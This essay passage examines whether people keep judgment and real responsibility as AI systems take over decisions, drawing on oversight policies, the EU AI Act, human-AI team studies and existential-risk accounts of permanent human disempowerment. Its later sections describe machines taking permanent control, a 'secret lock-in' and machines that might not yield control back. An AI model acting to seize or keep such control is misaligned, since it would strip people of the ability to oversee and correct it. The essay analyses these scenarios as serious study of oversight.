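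Sharma and colleagues consider deskilling disempowering only if people needed the lost skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. By that standard, the moral skills Vallor describes matter much more than mental arithmetic.

Some people find that chatbots improve their judgment. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Most felt more capable of shaping their lives. Koh, whose son is autistic, had not known what to ask clinicians and could now judge their expertise. But Travis, who used AI for data analysis, caught himself wanting to ask it for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". The study, led by Google employees, recorded how capable people felt, which may differ from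 how capable they were.

### When formulas beat experts

Human judgment is often not very good, which complicates the case for preserving it. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. The experts were clearly better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

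Formulas can be more accurate than experts partly because experts are inconsistent. A doctor may judge the same case differently on Monday morning and Friday evening, but a formula always gives the same answer. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated how each of 29 clinical psychologists diagnosed patients, and most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated.

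Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. For example, if a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, we should ignore it if we learn that he has just broken his leg. But Meehl and his colleagues Robyn Dawes and David Faust later warned that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many. The bakery fire really is an exception, but a crew leader who thinks every night is exceptional would do better to follow the rules.

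These findings are a strong argument for letting machines make many predictions, and AI can use far more information than Meehl's formulas could. If a machine predicts pipe bursts better than engineers do, the engineers should usually defer to it. But people chose what Meehl's formulas were meant to predict and which facts to use. People also have to decide how much risk of reoffending justifies keeping a man in prison, because a parole formula can only estimate the risk.

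### Means and ends

Aristotle says that people deliberate about how to reach their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. This suggests a simple division of labour in which people choose the ends and machines find the means.

Most real ends are too vague for people to set them and leave all the details to machines. Everyone on a town's governing board may want good water but disagree about whether to replace the lead pipes or build the reservoir first. A machine can estimate how many children the lead will harm and how likely a drought is, but somebody still has to decide how much harm to children would outweigh a summer of dry taps. That decision is partly about what "good water" means. The philosopher David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that much practical reasoning involves working out what would count as achieving what we want.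 If people left all the details to machines, they would gradually leave many of the ends to them as well.

Machines may also come to reason well about which ends are worth pursuing. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more thoughtful and trustworthy than advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Persuasive advice isn't necessarily right, but people may not always be better than machines at this kind of judgment.

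However, no one can easily check which of them is better. If the town builds the reservoir and a child suffers from lead poisoning, that doesn't show that the town weighed the two risks wrongly. Choices about ends hardly ever get the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. This is as much a reason to doubt an experienced mayor who is sure of her priorities as it is to doubt a machine, particularly one trained on users' approval. The case for leaving ends to the residents therefore has to rest on grounds other than better judgment, such as that they will live with the result and have the authority to choose it.

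People can take advice and still exercise their own judgment. They often adopt a goal because a friend gave them a good reason, and the goal is no less their own. A board member who changes her mind about the lead pipes after reading a machine's argument has exercised judgment if she could explain the argument to a family in the old quarter and would have noticed if it were flawed. Learning to spot bad arguments that well probably takes years of arguing with people who are willing to tell her she is wrong.

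## What it takes for people to bear responsibility in institutions

Responsibility for an institution has at least six parts, and people can lose one while keeping the others. Suppose a town's governing board has told its machines to replace old pipes at the lowest cost per household, and the machines put the old quarter last because its narrow streets are expensive to dig up. Board members may have excellent judgment and still bear no real responsibility for this plan if they can't change the instruction or never have to face the families who keep drinking water with lead in it.

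### Six parts of responsibility

A board with *authority over purposes* can tell the machines to protect children first and save money second. It also needs to keep using that authority. Prewitt (2019) argues in *What Are Institutions?* that people produce institutions as well as consume what they provide, and that they work out their values by trying to act on them. He gives the example of someone who offers help, notices that the other person feels condescended to, and understands generosity better as a result. Similarly, the board may not discover what is wrong with "lowest cost per household" until it sees which streets come last.

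*Understanding* requires someone independent of the machines' supplier who can tell the board why the old quarter came last and what it would cost to put it first. The members don't all have to be engineers themselves.

Members also need the *time and power to refuse*. A board that has to rush through hundreds of plans can't judge any of them properly. Refusing a plan helps only if the town can manage while it waits for a better one, which requires some bargaining power and a crew that has kept up its skills.

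*Answerability to those affected* means that a family in the old quarter can demand reasons from a particular person, and can appeal or vote her out if the reasons are bad. The *ability to repair* means that the board can change the instruction behind a bad plan as well as the plan itself. If it only moves the old quarter up the list, the machines will put some other awkward neighbourhood last next year. Finally, the board needs *trained successors*, who have observed a few hard decisions before they have to make one.

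No one person has to do all this. In most towns today, councillors set the purposes, engineers understand the pipes and courts hear complaints. Two recent philosophical accounts disagree about how widely an institution has to spread these abilities.

### Yao's five capacities

Yao imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly once somebody sets the goal, but has no rightful authority to choose goals. Yao thinks people would still need five capacities. *End-setting* is the ability to state and revise what a system is for. *Reason-giving* is the ability to connect a result to considerations that the people concerned can test. *Contestability* is the standing and know-how to challenge a decision, and *refusal and revision* is the ability to leave an arrangement and build another. People learn and renew these four through the fifth, *participation* in shared practices such as public hearings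 and meetings where doctors discuss difficult cases.

Yao calls the loss of these capacities *capacity dissolution*. The results stay good, or even improve, while people lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair what produces them. In one example, a public agency sends an applicant a clear and correct decision, but nobody she can reach is able to explain why the rule is the way it is. This can happen even if specialists keep their skills and the agency still has an appeals procedure.

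To guard against it, Yao proposes that institutions write a short *capacity impact statement* before they adopt a system. The statement would record which practice will change and who is responsible for it, what ability the practice built or demonstrated, who needs that ability, how people will keep using it, and what observable sign should trigger a review. Suppose junior engineers at the waterworks used to learn the network by drafting the yearly plan. The town might let machines draft the plan, have the juniors defend it at a public meeting, and review the arrangement if two juniors in a row couldn't defend it.

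The trigger matters because without it, capacity dissolution is hard to disprove, since a critic can claim a hidden loss however good the results are. Yao's argument is conceptual, with no measurements of how often capacity dissolution happens. It also assumes that a machine can't have authority over purposes. Anyone who thinks a machine could earn that authority by choosing wisely will want a reason for the assumption.

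### Control without a hand on the switch

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) begins with weapons that choose their own targets. Diplomats and campaigners widely agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but nobody had explained in detail what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for it.

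The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts were different. Software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly failed this condition because it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A leak detector could fail in the same way if it had learned to recognise the neighbourhoods where inspectors used to look.

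The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. An operator who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on doesn't meet this condition, but an official who is far from the machine when it acts may meet it if she knew the machine's limits when she decided to use it.

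The tracing condition requires the same person to understand how the system behaves and to accept responsibility for what it does. Suppose the supplier's programmers know that the leak detector fails in hard frost, but assume that the board will take this into account. The board accepts responsibility for the water but believes that the detector always works. Everyone is conscientious, but no one meets the condition, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the system is outside human control.

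| Part of responsibility | Yao | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over purposes | Affected people can question and revise them | Some human's reasons guide the system, even if they are bad reasons |
| Understanding | Spread among the public, officials and experts | At least one person who designs or uses the system |
| Power to refuse | People can leave without a hidden penalty | Someone in the chain can act to prevent harm |
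| Answerability | People get reasons they can use, and remedies | Someone knows that others may hold her responsible |
| Repair | Required | Not a separate requirement |
| Successors | Newcomers need hard cases | Users need training |

A waterworks could meet both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions if its one chief engineer understood the machines completely and accepted the blame for whatever they did. It would still fail by Yao's standard, because residents would depend on a single expert and could not test for themselves what she told them. A company that owned the plant and cared nothing for the old quarter could also meet the two conditions, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is still in control of it. They don't claim that control is enough to make a system good.

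Yao assumes perfect execution, which leaves a different gap, the husky problem. A town could have lively public meetings, patient explanations and a generous appeals procedure, all about a leak detector that was actually detecting neighbourhoods rather than leaks.

### Policies that add a person

Many governments that use algorithms require a human to take part in each decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. An agency can get round such a rule by having a clerk sign each decision. Another 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and the remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term.

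Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. London police checking a live facial recognition system believed its matches about three times as often as they should have. American judges, by contrast, often overrule algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, but they tend to do so by jailing people the algorithm recommended releasing. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations don't reliably help either, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

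He also finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's supreme court. The court allowed judges to see a risk score when sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same sentence without it. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to show it to judges if it is not allowed to change any.

The evidence is mixed. Green cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overruled many of an algorithm's errors. So people can sometimes catch such errors, and a policy that relies on them to do so could work, but it is careless to simply assume that they will.

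Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that any human checks on it work. The public would have to review and approve the document before the agency could use the algorithm. This rightly requires the evidence before anyone gets hurt. But it also requires a public that reads such documents and can tell a good one from a bad one, and a town whose residents have stopped paying attention to the waterworks may not have such a public.

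### Who gets the blame

A person who can't really control a system may still be useful to its builders, because she can take the blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC's summary of Elish's work, the nearest human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

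Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) presents Air France Flight 447 as the clearest example. In 2009, over the Atlantic, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The stall warning was confusing because it stopped when the measured speed was so low that the computer treated it as invalid, and started again when the pilots lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

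MIT Technology Review compares this crash with one in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

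Neither operator was blameless, and Elish's idea would be a bad one if it excused everyone who works with a machine. The tracing condition helps to divide the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a pilot has a duty to check before takeoff that the system will let her do what she should, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible. The Uber driver failed in a duty she could have carried out, whereas the pilots could hardly have found out beforehand how the stall warning would behave at speeds nobody expected an airliner to reach.

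In a case Green describes, Detroit police arrested a man because of a face match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but his superiors had chosen to give him a tool that was nearly always wrong, and they could have withdrawn it.

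### Article 14

The best-known oversight rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal when Green wrote. The final law requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, a rule that might have prevented the Detroit arrest.

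These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and deciding on welfare benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The listed high-risk uses include safety components in the water supply, so a European version of the governing town would have until December 2027.

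Article 14 covers understanding and the power to refuse more fully than most of the policies Green examined, and a separate article requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum time per decision and no minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch. Awareness of over-reliance is also a weak protection, because people in experiments still over-rely on automated systems after training. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of many high-risk decisions that affect them, but this right doesn't cover the category that includes water. A family in the old quarter could therefore have no right under the Act to an explanation, even if the plant has a trained overseer.

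### When a team does worse than its better half

Adding a person can also make decisions worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

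The result depended on who was better to begin with. Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate the difference.

| Share correct | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. People who are bad at it can't tell the machine's good advice from its bad advice, so they reject both.

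This is so hard because, in a yes-or-no decision, overruling the machine gives the right answer only when the machine was wrong. Overruling therefore improves results only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases where people overrule it. If people overruled the machine on 20 of every 100 hotel reviews and were right 40% of the time, for example, they would correct 8 reviews and spoil 12, which would produce the hotel result. If a machine is wrong in only 5% of cases, the person has to find a group of cases where it is wrong more than 50% of the time, over ten times its usual rate, and such a group gets harder to find as the machine improves.

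Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI and shows the same pattern. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

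People and AI did better when each handled a different part of the work, though the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The studies measured performance on the task at hand, so we can't tell from them what happens to people's skills or their control over an institution. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some errors may have gone unnoticed.

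A person's check on a machine is also less useful if she learned the job from that machine. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a hospital where young radiologists train on scans that an AI has marked, and the AI learns from the diagnoses they confirm. The radiologists' readings and the AI's would come to match, even when both missed a tumour. The example is hypothetical, but it suggests that overseers need some training that doesn't involve the machine.

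### Who runs AI research

The companies that build AI are now testing these ideas in their own work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact figure deserves some caution. In the same month OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced a system that could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities".

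If that is true, people at OpenAI have kept their authority over purposes. The statement doesn't cover the other five parts. Researchers who stopped following the experiments could gradually lose that authority, like a board that leaves all the details to machines. It also matters which people set the priorities, because AI research affects almost everyone and few people have a say in it.

A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that code submissions per developer had reached 2.09 times their baseline. Programmers normally review one another's changes before adding them to a shared program. If they spend the same total hours on reviewing, each change gets about 48% of the time it used to, so a 30-minute review would shrink to a little over 14 minutes.

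Yet the revert rate, the share of changes that developers later undo, stayed flat. A reassuring explanation is that reviewers used to spend more time than they needed, or that better code and automatic tests have made up for the shorter reviews. Changes may also have become smaller. A company need not spend as long on reviews as it used to if the results are just as good.

A worrying explanation for the flat revert rate is that nobody is looking for faults. Developers revert a change only when somebody notices a fault, and people who review in half the time may notice fewer. Some faults take months to appear. By then other code depends on the faulty change, so developers patch it instead, and the patch doesn't count as a revert. A flat rate also means that the number of reverted changes per developer has roughly doubled, along with the total number of changes.

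We can't tell from the revert rate which reading is right. A company could find out more by inserting known faults, as with the official who signs machine decisions, or by tracing serious failures to the changes that caused them. It could also ask someone to explain a change she approved last month. If the program works well but she can't explain the change, she and her colleagues have the problem Yao describes.

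### Juries and later voting

Mill hoped that jury service would educate people, which is hard to test because public-spirited people are more willing to serve. In a 2002 study of one county in Washington State, the political scientist John Gastil and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing jurors with each other, using court and voting records. Some trials end early for reasons jurors can't control, such as a sudden guilty plea. Jurors who had reached a verdict in a criminal trial went on to vote more often than those whose trial had ended without one, after allowing for how often they had voted before.

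A larger study in 2008, with more than 13,000 jurors from several states, found that voting increased mainly among people who had rarely voted before and who had deliberated in criminal cases. Serving on a civil jury had no such effect overall. But a closer analysis by Valerie Hans, Gastil and Traci Feller in 2014 found that civil jurors did vote more afterwards if their jury had twelve members or had to reach a unanimous verdict.

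The result for unanimous juries fits the idea that responsibility changes people, because every juror can block the verdict. The result for jury size fits less well, since a juror has a smaller share of the decision among twelve than among six. Perhaps larger juries argue better. The changes were modest, and voting is a small part of public life, but these studies come closer than most to showing that a few days of real responsibility can change what people do later.

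### Citizens' assemblies

A *citizens' assembly* is like a jury for public policy. Organisers choose people by lot, give them evidence and experts to question, and ask them for recommendations. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a paper on using AI to help citizens deliberate, cites studies in which participants in such forums learned more about the issues, changed their views in response to evidence and felt more able to influence politics.

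The best evidence that this lasts comes from a related event, a long weekend of discussion in 2019 called America in One Room. More than 500 randomly selected registered voters discussed five national issues. James Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2024 that participants voted differently from a comparison group about a year after the event, and attributed the difference to greater political engagement. But when Ramon van der Does and Vincent Jacquet reviewed 60 studies of the longer-term and wider effects of such forums, published up to 2018, they considered most of the findings tentative. Jury duty is compulsory, but most people invited to an assembly decline, so assemblies may mostly be educating people who were already interested.

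Assemblies can be for show too. In 2019 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter". The government then weakened or dropped many of them, and when the members met again in 2021 they gave its response an average of 3.3 out of 10. By contrast, the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, made up of 24 people who have served on earlier panels. The council chooses the topics for new assemblies and follows up on what politicians do with the results, so experienced members are always there to work with newcomers.

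The other difficulty is scale, because an assembly usually has between 50 and 200 members. A town of 20,000 adults that gave 100 of them a seat each year would reach about one in five over forty years. To reach the same share, a country of 50 million adults would need more than 1,600 assemblies of 150 people every year. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to summarise contributions, translate and moderate so that many more people could deliberate at once, but not to reach conclusions for them. They acknowledge that such summaries tend to under-represent minority views. In the governing town, those might well be the views of the old quarter.

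### What the involvement of people may cost

If people develop by taking part in decisions, a town might accept somewhat worse decisions in return. How much worse depends on which decisions people make and who suffers from their mistakes.

In an invented example, 10,000 households a year apply for help with their water bills, and a machine gets 5% of the decisions, or 500, wrong. A clerk checks every decision and overrules 400, but is right in only 160 of those cases. She corrects 160 mistakes and adds 240, which brings the total to 580. Involving a person therefore means that 80 more households get the wrong decision. This would be hard to defend to them, and the clerk is probably not learning much either.

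Suppose she hears appeals instead. Households that appeal are more likely than average to have a real complaint, and they can give her information the machine didn't have, such as that a lodger has moved out. If 400 appeal and she rightly reverses 180 decisions and wrongly reverses 40, the total falls to 360. Her involvement now improves the results, and somebody has to face applicants in person. But Green notes that many people lack the time or knowledge to appeal, and nobody appeals against money they shouldn't have received. A random check of a few hundred other decisions would correct few mistakes, but the board could learn from it whether the machine was wrong more often in some streets than in others.

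Moving people from routine cases to appeals and audits therefore often adds few mistakes, and may even prevent some. Choices about purposes are harder to assess this way, because people disagree about what would count as a mistake. The same difficulty arises with jury verdicts. In an American study from the 1960s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided more than 3,500 criminal trials. The judges agreed with the jury in about three-quarters of them. In most of the others, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted, and nobody could say for certain which of them was right. Americans have kept juries anyway, partly because they don't want the state to be able to imprison people without persuading some of their neighbours.

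That argument works for choosing between a reservoir and new mains, but much less well if the board's choice leaves children drinking lead. The town could set a limit on lead that no vote can override, have the machines replace any pipe that puts the water over the limit, and let the board choose among the plans that meet it. The board would have fewer decisions to make, and somebody would still have to choose the limit. The residents could do that themselves, after hearing from doctors and the families in the old quarter.

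## Whether a comfortable but passive population would be flourishing

If residents set the limit on lead too high, they can lower it next year. Even a town that had become passively dependent on its machines could get help from engineers and lawyers elsewhere. But if every town on Earth became this dependent, no one elsewhere could help. Writers on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's whole future, classify such a world in several ways, and only some of these classifications would count it as a catastrophe if everyone in it were healthy and content.

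### How writers on existential risk classify it

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his definition, which covers any outcome that would end intelligent life from Earth "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Humanity could lose its potential without anyone dying. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom described two ways this could happen. In *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. In *flawed realisation*, it reaches maturity, but the result is dismal and humanity can't fix it.

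A contented, passive humanity could end up in either class. The world would be a case of stagnation if its machines maintained existing services but stopped inventing, and of flawed realisation if they became as advanced as possible but used their abilities badly. If they used those abilities very well, the world might belong in neither class, however passive its people were.

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction and a collapse with no recovery, he includes the unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but has little or no value. According to the EA Forum's page on dystopia, he divides these dystopias by how many inhabitants want them. A contented population could only be living in a *desired dystopia*, which most of its people want. His examples include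 worlds that never recognise some serious injustice and worlds in which people replace themselves with machines that can't feel. These examples all involve something wrong besides passivity.

Ord also says that merely locking in the present state of civilisation would be a catastrophe if humanity could have done far better. Because "catastrophe" here compares a future with what might have been, and "flourishing" describes how people's lives go, people could flourish in a future that counts as a catastrophe. The EA Forum page points out that, under classical utilitarianism, a world where everyone permanently has the life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries might count as a dystopia. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing such a world as barren just because it is a tiny fraction as good as the best one.

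William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) distinguishes *surviving*, which means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from *flourishing*, which is how good the future will be if we survive. In its example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but can then expect a future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much.

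MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment, like extinction, as a failure to survive. This seems odd if the disempowered people are happy, but he may be assuming that whoever took power would waste most of the future's potential. In an essay in the series, he and Fin Moorhouse allow that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if the systems converged on the right moral view and acted on it. MacAskill also leaves aside whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process. So a reader could accept everything in the essays and still be unsure whether it is bad in itself for people to have no say.

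In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat *permanent human disempowerment* as a separate endpoint from extinction and irreversible collapse. People in this condition may be numerous and prosperous, but they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic way of regaining it. Estimates of existential risk based only on the chance of a disaster and the chance of failing to recover leave out this endpoint, because it needs no disaster.

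Delegating decisions to machines isn't disempowerment in their sense if people can revise the arrangement. They understand agency as a practical ability to shape objectives, challenge decisions and change the rules. A population could have that ability for years without using it. They acknowledge that deciding which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count requires moral judgment. Their analysis is conceptual, and they don't estimate how likely the outcome is.

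### How much has to be lost

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) examines definitions that could settle such cases. Under one that she thinks may be close to the best, an event is an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. She sets the value of painless human extinction at zero. "A large fraction" might mean 90%, though she says 50% would also be reasonable.

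In the invented figures below, machines take permanent control and provide a comfortable, passive life for everyone.

| Expected value before | Value of the comfortable world | Share lost | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 95% | Yes |
| 100 | 30 | 70% | Only with the 50% threshold |
| 40 | 30 | 25% | No |
| 20 | 30 | None | No, the world gains by half |

The expected value beforehand might be only 20 because people in control of their own future had a good chance of destroying it. On this definition, giving up control could then be an improvement. Someone who cares about humanity's potential might disagree, because the best futures were possible before and no longer are. Greaves suggests that the two approaches are equivalent once "potential" is properly understood, which would mean giving little weight to wonderful futures that were never likely.

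The figure of 30 must come from a theory of what makes lives good and allow for the chance that the machines later turn out to be less benign than they seemed. Greaves mostly discusses lost welfare, but she accepts in principle that a large enough loss of another kind of value could count too. A critic who thinks self-government is valuable in itself can therefore use the definition, but it doesn't specify how valuable self-government is.

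### Four contented populations

The people in these four populations are equally healthy and content, and machines provide for them equally well.

- The *locked-in* population decides nothing and could not take back control if it wanted to.
- The *resting* population also decides nothing, but could take back control.
- In the *divided* population, a minority runs the institutions while the majority lives as it pleases.
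- The *busy* population spends its days on work kept for show, which it believes is real, and has no other say in how things run.

The table shows whether a comfortable but passive population would be doing well by the standards of hedonism, desire theory, an objective list that includes participation, and Pettit's view that people should be free from domination.

| | Locked-in | Resting | Divided | Busy |
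|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Flourishing, because people feel good | Flourishing, for the same reason | Flourishing, if both groups feel good | Flourishing, if they enjoy the work and never find out |
| Desire theory | Flourishing only if nobody wants a say | Flourishing, and anyone who wants the option of control has it | Flourishing, if people who want to run things can | Not flourishing if they want to be useful, because they aren't |
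| Objective list | Missing participation for good | Missing participation, but could have it | The minority has it and the majority doesn't | Missing participation, and wrong about their own lives |
| Non-domination | Dominated, because nobody can check the provider | Free, if they don't need the provider's permission to resume control | Free only if the majority can remove the minority | Dominated, because their work gives them no control |

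The last row is about domination, which is distinct from well-being. A dominated person may have a very good life, like the slave with the gentle master, and a free person may be miserable. So someone can consistently say that the locked-in people are flourishing and that they ought not to be in that position.

Hedonists would rate life in the four populations as equally good now, but it might stay good for longer in some than in others. If the locked-in population's provider began to neglect its people, nobody could do anything about it. The resting population could take back control, which gives a hedonist a reason to prefer it, provided that doing so would be more likely to prevent misery than to cause it.

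The busy population is the most active but does worst overall. Its work doesn't protect anyone or satisfy anyone's wish to be useful. Filling the locked-in population's days with invented jobs would leave it no better off by three of the four standards.

### Choosing for people not yet born

If everyone alive voted to hand over control for good, even after a fair debate, their grandchildren would not have consented. According to Convergence Analysis, Ord compares locking in an unambitious future to parents choosing not to educate a child. The child isn't suffering now, but may already have lost most of what her life could have been.

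Staying does not necessarily show that the grandchildren consent. In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume ridiculed a similar argument about governments. He compared it to claiming that a man freely accepts a ship's captain by staying aboard, even though he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea.

Every generation shapes the next without its consent, though, by choosing the language it learns and the cities it lives in. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson proposed limiting this influence by having laws and constitutions expire after about 19 years, because he calculated that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead by then. James Madison replied that letting everything lapse would cause chaos, and that the living owe something to the dead for improvements they still enjoy. These are good objections to automatic expiry, but they don't apply to a rule that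 lets the living repeal what they inherit, and a locked-in population has no such rule.

The Amish in the United States are a real-world comparison. Under a 1972 Supreme Court ruling, they may take their children out of school at about 14. Most of the children later choose to join the church, though critics say they have too little education to live comfortably anywhere else. Some still leave, but people in a locked-in world would have no different society to move to.

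The philosopher Derek Parfit noticed a problem that complicates the grandchildren's complaint. If their ancestors had kept control, people would have lived differently, met different partners and had different children. Within a few generations, almost nobody in the locked-in population would have existed without the decision to give up control. If their lives are good, they can't easily say that the decision made them worse off, because the alternative was never being born. But a complaint about domination doesn't require them to be worse off than they would have been. A child born into slavery has the same difficulty in claiming that slavery harmed her, and nobody thinks this justifies keeping her enslaved.

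Keeping open the option of human control also leaves later generations with the burden of maintaining it. They can stop maintaining it, however, whereas people who inherit no way to take control can't create one. If each generation is free to give up control, one of them may eventually do so for everyone who comes after. Mill said in *On Liberty* that freedom doesn't include being free to sell oneself into slavery, and he was thinking of a man who would bind only himself. The argument against a generation that would bind others looks at least as strong.

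### Whether the ability to resume control survives disuse

A resting population that could resume control today may not be able to in a century if nobody practises. Resuming control requires skills that fade, people who notice a reason to use them, and machines that yield control.

A simple model shows how much it matters whether a population can regain the ability after losing it. Let *d* be the chance that a population with the ability loses it in any generation, and *r* the chance that a population without it regains it. In the long run, the population has the ability *r*/(*r* + *d*) of the time. If *d* is 10% and *r* is 30%, that is 75% of the time. If *r* is zero, the first loss is permanent. With *d* still at 10%, the chance that a population starting with the ability still has it is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, after ten generations, and about 0.5% after fifty.

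The locked-in population therefore differs in that *r* is zero, which nobody can observe directly. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. To show that it is impossible, one would have to explain what prevents it.

Hebrew had not been an everyday spoken language for well over a thousand years when people in Palestine revived it in the late nineteenth century. They could do this because Jews everywhere had continued to pray, write and argue about scripture in it. Nobody kept up Etruscan, and scholars who can pronounce its inscriptions still understand only part of the language. So *r* may stay high for a long time if people keep using the ability, even for a quite different purpose. However, nobody was in a position to stop Hebrew's revival, and a population that tried to take back its power stations might meet more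 resistance.

If the machines taught anyone who asked, *r* would be high in practice, but people could resume control only with the provider's permission. On Pettit's view they would still be dominated, because the provider could refuse.

People may also be wrong about which population they belong to. Greaves imagines a "secret lock-in", in which a dictatorship takes over the world. People organise to overthrow it, but only the dictator's inner circle knows that AI has made this impossible. Life is grim in her example, but the same mistake would be easier to make in comfort, because nobody would be trying to overthrow anything. A population could believe for centuries that its passivity was temporary. Greaves thinks it natural to say that the catastrophe happens at the takeover and not when people discover the truth. Similarly, a town that learns from a failed drill that it can't run its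 water plant had already lost the ability before the drill.

Regular drills like the governing town's would show a population whether it could still take control, but the people who took part would no longer be passive. Over many generations, a resting population seems likely to become locked-in or divided.

### Whether machines or a minority can make up for it

Writers on existential risk don't usually insist that the value of the future must come from humans. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Ord as saying that his focus on humanity isn't meant to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*. Greaves says that it need not be a catastrophe if another intelligent, sentient kind of being replaced humans as the dominant species. Even machines that felt nothing might avert a catastrophe by creating large numbers of other beings with good lives.

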